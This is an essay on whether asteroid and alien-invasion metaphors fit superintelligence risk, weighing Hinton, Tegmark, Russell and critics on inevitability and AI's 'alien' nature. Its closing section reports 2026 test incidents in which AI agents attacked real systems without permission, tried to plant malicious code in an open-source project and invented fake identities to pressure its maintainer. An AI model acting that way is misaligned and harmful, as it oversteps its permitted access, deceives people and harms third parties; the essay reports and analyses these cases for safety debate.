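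An AI can also use its knowledge of people to help them. If King Midas had asked an AI that understood people to turn everything he touched to gold, it would have known that he still wanted to eat. This knowledge makes a well-meaning AI more helpful and a misaligned one more dangerous. Rosenberg partly concedes this when he asks what chance people would have *if* these systems' goals are misaligned with theirs.

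His argument does refute the idea that a machine made by people and trained on their writing must be safer than a stranger. It also supports some of his proposals better than others. His proposals to outlaw systems designed to manipulate their users and to keep humans involved in critical decisions both follow from worries about AI's knowledge. His proposed ban on research towards sentient AI depends on a separate assumption, that an AI's dangerous aims would come from sentience.

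### From "they are arriving" to "we are creating them"

The versions differ most in what they leave people able to do.

| Version | Where the aliens are | Who can act, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 article | A few decades away | Researchers can study the problem before the arrival |
| Russell's email | 30 to 50 years away | Someone can answer on humanity's behalf |
| Harris, 2016 | 50 years away | Everyone can get ready, without knowing how long it takes |
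| Hinton, 2023 | Already on Earth | The public can recognise them |
| Hinton, 2025 | In a fleet, about ten years away | Governments can organise a defence |
| Hinton, 2026 | Under construction | Companies can decide what to build |

The change in wording was less orderly than the dates suggest. Hinton's July 2025 interview already had "creating" in its title, before the fleet image appeared, and the notes from Keen On use both together. Rosenberg had combined the two in 2020. But by late 2026 Hinton was leading with "creating", which changes who is responsible, because nobody on Earth decides whether an alien fleet sets out, while some of the people making the aliens can make them differently.

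Hinton has described that choice in terms of money. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that if he had stock options and wanted to get to a trillion dollars quickly, he would "just build a huge computer and get on with it". If he cared about the future of humanity, he might try lots of bets in the hope of developing "better beings". Talk of developing better beings would make no sense for an approaching alien fleet, because its crew's character is already formed. In an interview with GZERO Media (2025), he likened AI models to alien beings who need to be taught empathy along with intelligence, and he told Keen that engineers should give AI a mother's instincts towards people. These ideas about upbringing fit with his belief that nobody will stop AI development, which leaves the character of the beings as the main thing still undecided.

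He has another comparison that suits this purpose better than aliens do. In the July 2025 interview published by Digital Watch, he said that people are in the position of someone with a very cute tiger cub, and that they had better worry about what happens when it grows up. He told One Decision that a grown tiger will certainly be able to kill its owner, so the owner has to be sure that it won't want to. The tiger cub covers premises 2 and 3, and it also includes an owner who chose to take on the danger. Its weakness is that zookeepers know a lot about how tigers grow up, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

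Hinton may not have settled on "alien" as a description of AI. In Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he also said of today's models in 2026, "They're beings like us", and argued that they are already conscious. The two descriptions are consistent if he means that AI is like people in having experiences but unlike them in how it learns and thinks. But an audience that hears only one description will get a very different idea of AI from an audience that hears only the other.

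### Invasion, conquest and fiction

Most people know aliens from films in which they invade, so the comparison can remind them of those films. According to Digital Watch, when Hinton spoke in July 2025, the session's host introduced him by joking, "if AI wasn't enough, why not make it extraterrestrial?" The 2014 article began with a film and warned readers in its opening lines against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction.

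Colonial history is another source of the fear. Hawking warned in 2010 that a visit from aliens might turn out as badly for humans as Columbus's landing in America did for the people already living there. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, quotes him as saying that "we only have to look at ourselves" to see how intelligent life might become something people wouldn't want to meet. Livio pairs this with Hawking's fear that full AI could end the human race, and notes that together they could even imply that people should neither look for advanced aliens nor try to build superior machines.

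Conquest is a poor model for AI. European empires wanted land, gold and labour, and being intelligent doesn't make a machine want them. The history also doesn't support premise 3 in the way it seems to, because the Europeans were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had guns, ocean-going ships and local allies, and they carried diseases to which Indigenous Americans had no immunity. The history does show that a gap in power can be disastrous for the weaker side, whatever its cause.

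A defender can answer that the argument requires only a gap in capability and unknown aims, not an invasion. In *Stuart Russell*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, Russell makes the argument without aliens. He reasons that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, that people will eventually build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that they will then have to retain power "forever" over entities far more powerful than themselves. His evidence is how humans have treated other species, which is a better guide than colonial history because humans and other species really do differ in intelligence.

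This answer works for the 2014 message, whose senders might want anything, but not for the fleet. Calling it an invasion fleet replaces premise 2 with the assumption that the aliens are hostile. The image also suggests a military response, which wouldn't help in deciding how to train an AI. Hinton's own remedies of empathy and maternal instinct would be absurd against an invasion.

Alexey Turchin's *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* rates the risk of an alien invasion as minuscule. It lists a "SETI-attack", named after the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, among the biggest risks. In such an attack, a hostile civilisation could send a signal containing instructions for a computer and a program to run on it. No ship would reach Earth, and the attack would work only if people built the computer.

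## The objection that these images hide the builders and make AI look unstoppable

Turchin's hostile signal could do no harm unless people built a computer to run it. An asteroid or an alien fleet would need no such help, and the main objection to both comparisons starts from that difference. It has five steps:

1. In both comparisons, the threat exists before anyone on Earth makes a choice about it.
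2. People can therefore only deflect it, prepare for it or submit to it.
3. Someone who reasons about AI from either comparison will tend to consider only those options.
4. But superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and it will exist only if people build it, so they can also decide not to.
5. The comparisons therefore hide the one option that would remove the danger completely.

Step 3 is the easiest to dispute, because a careful reader can use a comparison without copying every option in it. Tegmark let deflecting the asteroid stand for pausing AI development, which is a way of not building something. But if everyone on Earth stopped work for a year, the asteroid and the aliens would keep coming, while superintelligence would get no closer. People who want to stop an asteroid have to raise money and build rockets, whereas with AI the people who want superintelligence have to raise money and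 build data centres. This difference would shrink if AI systems began developing their own successors without human help, a stage that Hinton thinks is close.

| | Asteroid | Aliens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the threat about | Nobody | The aliens | Companies, with investors' money and governments' permission |
| Who gains from it | Nobody, outside *Don't Look Up* | Possibly the aliens | The companies and their shareholders, states that want an advantage, and people who use the products |
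| What people can do before it exists | Nothing, because it is older than humanity | Nothing, because the aliens already exist | Refuse to build it, delay it, or set conditions for building it |
| Whom people can hold responsible | Officials who fail to respond | The aliens, in theory, and officials who fail to prepare | The builders, and officials who let them go ahead |

The president in *Don't Look Up* is to blame for wasting the chance to stop the comet, but nobody is to blame for the comet itself. A company that built a misaligned superintelligence would be to blame for creating the danger, so a government can impose rules on the company in advance, such as requiring it to prove that its system is safe or to pay for any harm the system does.

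### "Superintelligence will arrive by 2030"

A forecast can hide the builders even without comparing AI to an asteroid or aliens. "Superintelligence will arrive by 2030" leaves them out and makes the technology sound like something that comes on its own, as a storm does. A version that includes them might be "A few companies are trying to build superintelligence by 2030, and their governments are letting them."

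A reader of the second version can ask which companies these are, who is paying them and what would make them stop. The second version also replaces the first's forecast with a description of what people are trying to do, and they might fail. A writer who wants to keep the forecast could write "Companies will probably build superintelligence by 2030 unless they decide not to." That condition wouldn't make sense for an asteroid, which can't decide whether to hit Earth.

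In *The Inevitability Machine*, Johnson recommends a similar exercise, replacing "AI" in the headline "AI will take your job" with "decisions a company made about whether and how to use a tool". In his view, making AI the subject presents a company's decision as a technological trend that no one in particular is responsible for.

The exercise shows who is responsible, but it can't show that the forecast is wrong, because something that people cause can still be very hard to prevent. For example, "Drivers will kill thousands of people on American roads next year" names the people responsible, and it is almost certain to come true.

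### The same complaint about the comet

Climate campaigners raised the same objection to *Don't Look Up*, because people cause climate change and nobody causes a comet. Brian Connelly put it most fully in Avidly's *A Comet is Not a Metaphor* (2022). He grouped the film with others that shift the climate crisis onto "some agency well beyond the actions of humanity", such as the asteroid in *Armageddon* and the solar flares in *2012*. He argued that a comet relieves people of their part in causing the crisis and also changes the remedy, because the world either stops a comet or doesn't, and nobody has to live differently in the meantime. Connelly thinks climate change comes from the way people live and from the faith in manufacturing and innovation that politicians offer as the cure.

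Climate Outreach, which advises campaigners on engaging the public, was kinder to the film. It thought the comet made the story dramatic and easy to follow, and gave viewers enough distance from the climate crisis to laugh. But it pointed out that climate change, unlike the comet, is gradual, hurts some people far more than others and has human causes. It also worried about what viewers would do afterwards, because the characters can do little but wait for the US government or a billionaire to deal with the comet, whereas real people can have some political influence when they act together.

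A climate advocate writing for Common Dreams (2022) enjoyed the film but suggested a different image, in which small meteorites hit your town every day and keep getting bigger and more frequent. In that version, there is no date after which everything is lost, and preventing every tenth of a degree of warming is worth the effort. The writer also thought the comet metaphor put too little blame on the fossil fuel industry, which had spent decades distorting science and blocking climate policy.

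Nathan Robinson defended the film in Current Affairs' *Critics of “Don’t Look Up” Are Missing the Entire Point* (2021). He was answering reviewers who thought its message was that people are too stupid to save themselves, but his answer also applies to the complaint about the comet. People cause the failure throughout the film, because the president abandons a workable plan so that a smartphone company can get the comet's metals. Robinson reads the company's untested scheme as a satire of geoengineering (large technical interventions in the climate) and the abandoned government mission as the equivalent of a Green New Deal. He had expected a comet story to leave out the inequality of climate change, since an impact kills everyone, but was pleased to see the billionaire and the president escape in a spaceship.

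Robinson is right that the film has villains, and they make it a better comparison for AI than an asteroid alone would be. But the smartphone company didn't launch the comet and only wants to profit from it. If the company had closed before the story began, someone would still have had to deflect the comet, whereas if every AI company closed, there would be no superintelligence.

Some of the complaints about the comet apply less to AI than to climate change. Superintelligence, unlike warming, could bring a single disaster that kills everyone, so the comet fits the harm from AI better than the harm from warming. But it fits the cause less well, because billions of people burn fossil fuels, while only a few well-known companies can build the most advanced AI. An image that hides those companies leaves out people whom a government could find and regulate.

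### Two camps with one objection

People who disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous agree that calling it inevitable hides a choice. They object mainly to the wider habit of describing AI as something that happens to people, rather than to the asteroid and alien comparisons in particular.

One camp consists of critics of the industry, such as O’Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, he calls the habit "the manufacture of inevitability". He argues that executives who say AGI is coming whether people like it or not are treating technology as a natural force. He thinks that when they say nobody can stop progress, they mean nobody can stop them.

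O'Sullivan also describes how such a belief could become self-fulfilling. Investors fund AGI companies because AGI seems near, researchers join them because the future seems to be there, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI then lack money and staff, and AGI comes closer because people expected it. Rivalry between the United States and China adds to the effect by making a race look patriotic. Private investors keep the gains if AGI succeeds, but the public bears much of the losses if it fails.

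The best argument in his essay is about this feedback, which the asteroid comparison hides. Predicting an asteroid strike doesn't bring the asteroid closer, but forecasters can bring superintelligence closer by persuading investors that it is near. Even a warning could do this if it convinced a government that it had to build superintelligence first.

His suspicion of motives is less persuasive. He says the important question is who benefits from making people believe in AGI's arrival. If someone does benefit, that is a good reason to check the belief, but a company can profit from saying something true. He also says that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. That description fits some chief executives, but not Hinton, who left Google, or Tegmark, whose institute wants to prohibit superintelligence.

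O'Sullivan's evidence includes a long history of researchers promising human-level AI in a couple of decades, only for the date to slip. Hinton's forecasts have shortened instead. In May 2023 he told The Spectator that AI might become smarter than people in five years or in twenty, and by October 2026 he said humanity had a couple of years to adapt.

The other camp worries that AI could cause human extinction. Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, argues that no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI". He quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who deliberately echoed Robert Oppenheimer when he told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". He also quotes the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that bases its claim that AGI is inevitable on the second law of thermodynamics. Lovely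 replies that people deliberately choose to create technology, and that others can influence those choices, as they have before.

Thermodynamics doesn't support the movement's argument. Under the second law, the entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease. This holds whether the world bans superintelligence or builds it, so the law can't be used to predict which will happen.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made a more practical case in her December 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She wrote partly for people who feared AI and hoped to make it safe but had hardly considered delaying it. She questioned the assumption that AI has to be an arms race and listed valuable technologies that people have held back or abandoned. Her examples included the moratorium that biologists organised in the 1970s on some recombinant DNA experiments.

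The Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the choice to build superintelligence part of its central claim. Bensinger and colleagues write that *if* researchers build it with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the same condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is about as frightening as an asteroid, but it implies that people can avoid the disaster by not building superintelligence. Bensinger and colleagues argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent the catastrophe.

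The camps agree on policy more than their quarrels suggest. O'Sullivan would consider a requirement that developers demonstrate a system's safety before deploying it, and international limits on the most dangerous research. Hinton and Tegmark have asked for much the same. O'Sullivan would also give workers rights over the software that manages them, and he thinks debates about extinction draw attention away from the people AI is harming now. The camps disagree about which dangers deserve attention, but both can agree that companies are choosing to create these dangers.

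### Tegmark's cliff

Tegmark tells people who call superintelligence inevitable that not trying guarantees failure. That is a reason to try, but it isn't evidence that trying will work. He then replaces the asteroid with a cliff that humanity still has time to avoid by slowing down and changing course.

Replacing the asteroid with a cliff removes the image's main fault. A cliff stays where it is, so the danger comes entirely from the people moving towards it, and they can avoid it by stopping. The cliff also keeps the useful part of the asteroid image, a point beyond which nobody can turn back. Tegmark adds that people must first agree that the cliff exists and that falling off it benefits nobody.

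The image of humanity driving towards a cliff is also flawed, because most people have no say in how fast OpenAI or Google develops AI. According to Constantin, Hinton said in October 2026 that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. That comparison has a similar problem, since passengers can refuse to board a bus, but someone who never uses AI would still be exposed to a superintelligence that another person built. A more accurate image would show a few drivers racing one another towards the cliff with everyone else on board.

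Tegmark came close to this in an October 2025 interview with The World, *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. He compared bringing a smarter species to Earth with letting aliens invade, and said that "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco" should not make that decision alone. In this version of the alien comparison, people let the aliens in. Later in the interview, the host asked whether humans could pull the plug on a superintelligence that got out of hand. Tegmark said they could not, any more than they could unplug an invading alien fleet.

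His two answers show when the outside-threat image fits. Before anyone builds a superintelligence, the image is misleading, because people can still decline to build it. If they built one and lost control of it, they might well face something as independent of them as an alien fleet, and by then it would hardly matter that people had built it.

He also told The World that the chief executives of AI companies usually tell him in private that superintelligence is "kind of inevitable", and so dangerous that only they can build it safely. He responded with the example of human cloning, which he thinks could have made a lot of money but which scientists and the public rejected. Cloning is a useful counterexample to the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a country without human clones doesn't fall behind its rivals in science or war.

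### Hinton on stopping AI

Hinton names the builders whenever he says "we're creating" alien beings. Yet for much of the time he has been warning about AI, he has also said that nobody could stop its development.

In The Spectator's interview of 6 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton said it was as if aliens had landed. He saw no chance "whatsoever of getting a pause", because China would carry on if the West stopped. Asked about regrets, he offered what he called the standard excuse, that somebody else would have done his research if he hadn't.

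That November, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman of the *New Yorker* asked Hinton why people didn't just unplug AI. Hinton said it was not unreasonable to think the world would be better off without AI, as it might have been without fossil fuels, but that no single nation could stop it. He thought a United Nations that really worked might manage it, then doubted even that, because AI was so useful in medicine and could give a country an advantage in war. He said that stopping might be sensible but it was "far too late".

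He went on to say that he had no advice to give. He explained that people who warn about climate change know what a solution looks like, because they can tell the world to stop burning carbon or to take it out of the air, and the rest is political will. He said he knew of nothing similar for AI. But not building superintelligence, an option he had just dismissed, would also work, and it too depends on political will.

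By September 2026 Hinton's advice had changed. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. Two days later, Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that Hinton found the warning sensible. Hinton said it would be foolish to build systems more intelligent than people before anyone had worked out how to control them.

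Hinton repeated that AI can't really stop and that people shouldn't refuse to use it because of the risks, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview from 6 October. But he wanted companies to show that their most advanced systems were safe before releasing them, as the US Food and Drug Administration requires for new drugs, and thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. A private briefing with US senators had made him slightly more hopeful, although he noted that those who came were the ones already concerned. On 13 October he joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body that would write rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a record of failures.

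"It would be foolish to build it" and "it will not stop" are compatible, because the first is about what companies should do and the second is about what he expects them to do. His expectation has changed little since 2023, but he used to have no advice and now backs a slowdown, safety approval and an international body. His case against a pause had been that rivals would not join in, so he may have become readier to back a slowdown once the head of a leading company was asking for one.

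### Where the belief in inevitability comes from

Among people who build or study AI, the asteroid and alien comparisons probably contribute very little to the belief that AI is inevitable. Altman made his remark in 2019, two years before *Don't Look Up* and four before Tegmark's essay. The effective accelerationists cite physics and capital, the executives who talk to Tegmark cite their rivals, and Hinton cited China and AI's usefulness. None of them argues that AI is unstoppable because it resembles an asteroid or an alien fleet.

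The people who use these images also don't act like fatalists. Tegmark used the asteroid comparison to ask for a pause. Since 2023, Hinton has relied more on the alien comparison and has also proposed more government actions. If the comparison were a strong cause of fatalism, he would be an odd exception. It could still affect people who know little about how companies develop AI, but only experiments on audiences could settle that.

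Competition is a much better explanation, and Hinton gave The Spectator an example. Google had chatbots for some time before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release them, which he said a company can do only while it is the leader. Once OpenAI had given ChatGPT to Microsoft, he said, Google had to release its own because "there was no choice." Google could still have held its chatbots back, but that would have put it at a competitive disadvantage. It had held them back while it was the leader, which is hard to explain if the technology itself forces companies to release it.

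Tegmark writes that "no player can pause alone", but this doesn't mean that competing players can't pause together. When everyone at a concert is standing, one person who sits down can't see the stage, but if everyone sits, they can all see as well as before. Getting rival companies and governments to slow down is harder than getting a whole crowd to sit. The difficulty is in reaching and enforcing an agreement, though, and people have sometimes overcome such difficulties.

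Amodei's essay divides the task by who would have to agree. Anthropic can let outside evaluators work inside the company without anyone else's consent, and he committed it to doing so. Leading companies in democratic countries would have to agree on shared safety tests and limits to the speed of progress, and would need government help to do so, including antitrust waivers. Coordination with authoritarian governments comes last. The obstacles grow at each stage, but they are all decisions that people make.

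A single person can also be an obstacle. That same month, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026), a US senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down any AI system that looked dangerous. The bill failed because one other senator, from the same party, objected. Hinton doubted that a kill switch would work in the long run.

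## The objection that AI is neither incoming nor alien

Some critics reject both comparisons because they think superintelligence poses no threat, so nobody would need a kill switch or an agreement between rivals to slow down. They may mean that superintelligence isn't coming, that it wouldn't be dangerous if it came, or that other harms from AI deserve attention first. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, proof that superintelligence is possible would answer someone who says it isn't coming, but not someone who expects people to control it.

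A separate complaint is that "alien" is the wrong word for systems that learned from human writing.

### "We have no idea how to create such machines"

On 9 September 2026, several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied a day later in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to create a superintelligence or whether one is possible. He thinks that if one is possible, it is many key innovations away, and that making large language models bigger won't be nearly enough. The companies answer that their models will work out the missing steps by programming better versions of themselves. Newport considers this a rehash of I. J. Good's idea from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

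Newport is right that nobody has a proven design, but without one, nobody can be sure that superintelligence is far off. Someone would need a fair idea of which innovations are missing to say that there are many. Companies also built today's models without knowing how capable they would become. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who is often sceptical of claims about AI, said in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could achieve so much.

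Progress through late 2026 makes it hard to claim confidently that superintelligence isn't coming. By July an AI model had solved the unit distance problem, a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. It combined two areas of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Leading models scored under 1% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

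Large language models don't seem to be running out of room to improve, either. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its base models predict text they haven't seen. The research group METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 through 2025. The calculation doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI doing AI research, which is the part Newport doubts.

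None of these results is superintelligence, which would also have to excel at tasks whose results are harder to check than a proof. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Mitchell recalls Hinton saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell's explanation is that a job is more than a set of separate tasks, so AI can score well on the tasks and still be unable to do the job. This is a good reason to distrust Hinton's more recent estimate of a couple of years, but a much weaker reason to think superintelligence will never arrive.

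### A normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI and society at Princeton University, expect AI to change a great deal, but not suddenly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares it to electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to adopt them. Hospitals, courts and companies take years to change how they work, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a capable system can do only what people give it the means to do. They expect people to keep control of AI through measures such as audits, monitoring and restricted access.

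If they are right, the deadline in both comparisons is a mistake, because there will be no single day of arrival. Their argument is convincing for hospitals and courts, but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have it. If a company lost control of such a model, slow adoption in hospitals and courts would not matter much.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, offers another reason for calm, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs from a podcast interview. He argues that AI breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no one keeps a decisive advantage for long, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. In his view, if an AI tried to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant would be at least as smart and would block the attempt,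 as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

Spam filters improved because people could look at the spam that got through and try again. Like Hinton, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects that people would get no second chance with a superintelligence, and he thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of one. LeCun's defence also depends on the assistants staying loyal to their owners, so it assumes that their makers have solved alignment.

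Koçak and her co-authors used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causation, and seldom about present facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider human extinction unacceptable. The guests on one podcast don't represent all experts, but the result helps explain why the asteroid comparison persuades so few sceptics, who already want humanity to survive.

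### A story that suits the industry

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story of extinction. He finds it odd that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, could set off a panic, and is dismayed that so few journalists looked into where such claims come from. The rest assumed that the people who make AI must know best. Ball thinks the industry has encouraged this deference for years by cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose inventions no one else can understand. In his view, the real counter-argument is about this framing rather than probabilities.

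The criticism of the framing is fair, but it can't replace the argument about probabilities. A 10% chance of AI killing everyone would matter even if the people warning about it were self-important. Ball's own history also counts against the idea that the story belongs to the industry, because he traces the warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and to Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI.

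Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, sets aside the question of what the executives believe. She argues that talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, such as those from data centres and AI used in war. She also finds it suspicious that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026, just as opposition to data centres was spreading and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

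Lennard's objection could hold even if superintelligence is possible and dangerous, but it assumes that attention to extinction comes at the expense of attention to other harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with about 10,800 participants. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. Her own examples suggest the same, because the opposition to data centres grew during years of warnings about extinction.

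However, the experiments measured what individuals worry about, not how legislatures divide their limited time. A committee working on superintelligence may well postpone a bill on surveillance. Tegmark's comparison with keeping quiet about an asteroid doesn't solve that problem, because even a committee that took both superintelligence and surveillance seriously would have to decide how much time to give each.

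Newport thinks that belief in superintelligence contributes to present harm, because people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever care less about the damage they do on the way. His example is a set of OpenAI experiments in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate and hoping that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He wants outside intervention to make the companies act responsibly, so someone can consider superintelligence a fairy tale and still want much the same restraint as people who are terrified of it.

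### Is "alien" the wrong word?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mitchell counts "alien intelligence" among the metaphors that can mislead the public and even scientists. She still uses the phrase in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a lecture she gave in December 2025. There she applies it to babies and animals as well as AI, and recommends studying all of them with the same careful experiments. She told Quanta Magazine that AI systems learn and reason in ways "really different" from people's, even though they learned from human language.

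She seems to object mainly to the idea of AI as an individual mind, whether human or alien. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *AI … Minding Our Language* describes her article in *Science*, which examines "AI-as-mind" metaphors in general. In The Yale Review, she calls the term "artificial intelligence" a candidate for the field's original sin and presents the work of scholars who prefer to see language models as cultural and social technologies. They group these models with writing, the printing press, libraries and markets, which let people use what many others have learned.

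There are good reasons for this view. Nearly everything a language model learns at first comes from text that people wrote, and companies then pay workers to rate its answers, which shapes how it responds. A language model has no history or culture except humanity's, whereas aliens would have their own. Mitchell adds that a model has no body, no conception of itself and no desires that it generates for itself. If so, it makes no sense to ask what AI wants.

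Some researchers at Anthropic also find human psychology useful for describing models. They hypothesise that a model first learns from text to simulate many characters, and that further training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users meet. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) summarises this "persona selection" theory. On this theory, people can describe the assistant's goals and habits in roughly human terms because the model learned to play it from human writing. The shoggoth view, at the other extreme, holds that the underlying model is an agent in its own right and only acts the part of the assistant, so its own goals could be alien.

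The library comparison also has a weakness, because companies now give models tools and tasks and let them act, whereas a library doesn't do anything with its books. Freire and colleagues propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence, although people set those goals. That term seems to describe current AI better than either a library or a visitor from space.

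### Human words, unfamiliar methods

Rosenberg's point is that human data can teach a system to know people without making it like them. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that a system could also produce English sentences without meaning by them what an English speaker would. If a bank's AI prints "Lucie is high risk", it might be sorting customers by a category for which people have no name. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that this has happened.

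There may also be no mind behind the words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that a model may be repeating answers from its training text, like a student who has memorised the answer key, so good answers alone can't show that it is intelligent. But memorisation can't explain the unit distance result, because there was no solution to memorise.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) uses "alienness" for the tendency of language models to match human behaviour on the surface while relying on mechanisms unlike those of people. One of its examples is a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who looked inside medium-sized language models and found that they represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation, a little like adding three hours by turning the hand of a clock.

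A model can also give a mistaken account of its own method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out that the last digit had to be 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens. It had learned this explanation from people but had developed its own method of adding during training.

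A model's explanation of its answer can be some guide to what it is doing. Mitchell's group gave several 2025 models puzzles made of coloured grids, each built around a simple concept such as horizontal and vertical. When people solved a puzzle, they stated the rule its designers intended about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% when models solved one. In other cases the models relied on features that a person would ignore, such as the size of the numbers the researchers used to encode colours. But the rule a model stated almost always matched the answer it gave.

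Pierucci and colleagues suggest, more radically, that models may use concepts people can't express at all. Part of their case is mathematical. Anyone could in principle put all finite descriptions in a numbered list, starting with the shortest. If a system has infinitely many possible internal states, there are too many ways of dividing those states into two groups for any such list, so some divisions have no description. This is correct, but it is equally true of an idealised thermostat whose temperature can take any value. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are needed to find out whether trained models use any indescribable distinctions.

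These findings support the claim that AI is an alien kind of mind, at least in how it works, but they provide little evidence about whether it has alien aims. A pocket calculator also adds differently from how people do, and that difference gives no reason to worry about its aims.

### What the 2026 incidents show about aims

Better evidence about aims comes from what AI agents do when a task goes badly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government, sometimes with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers during one of these tests on 28 July and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 instances in total, involving Anthropic's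 Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

The most serious case involved an open-source software project. As Dunton (2026) describes it in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the AI's conduct included trying to add malicious code to the project and creating fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The AI tried to change the mind of a person who stood in its way, which neither an asteroid nor a library could do.

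The testers contributed to what happened. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it had set up the tasks wrongly, so that they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. A human employee given an impossible task might cheat too, though few would invent several people to bully a stranger. AISI also said it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed instructions not to deceive people.

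*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) examined why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. When AISI asked it about such an attack separately, though, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. Ignorance of human values therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model could state the relevant value, probably because it had learned it from people, but it attacked anyway. Anthropic's own October assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

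Anthropic had already assessed four other incidents in September, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

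The incidents support part of Hinton's argument about subgoals. People gave the models a task, and the models found harmful means that nobody had requested. Even if Mitchell is right that models have no desires of their own, that doesn't make them safe, because an assigned goal was enough to lead them to harmful means. The incidents don't show that the models were hostile. A hostile agent would want to hurt the maintainer, but this one seems to have treated the maintainer as an obstacle. That is closer to the indifference Russell illustrates with King Midas and the paper clips.

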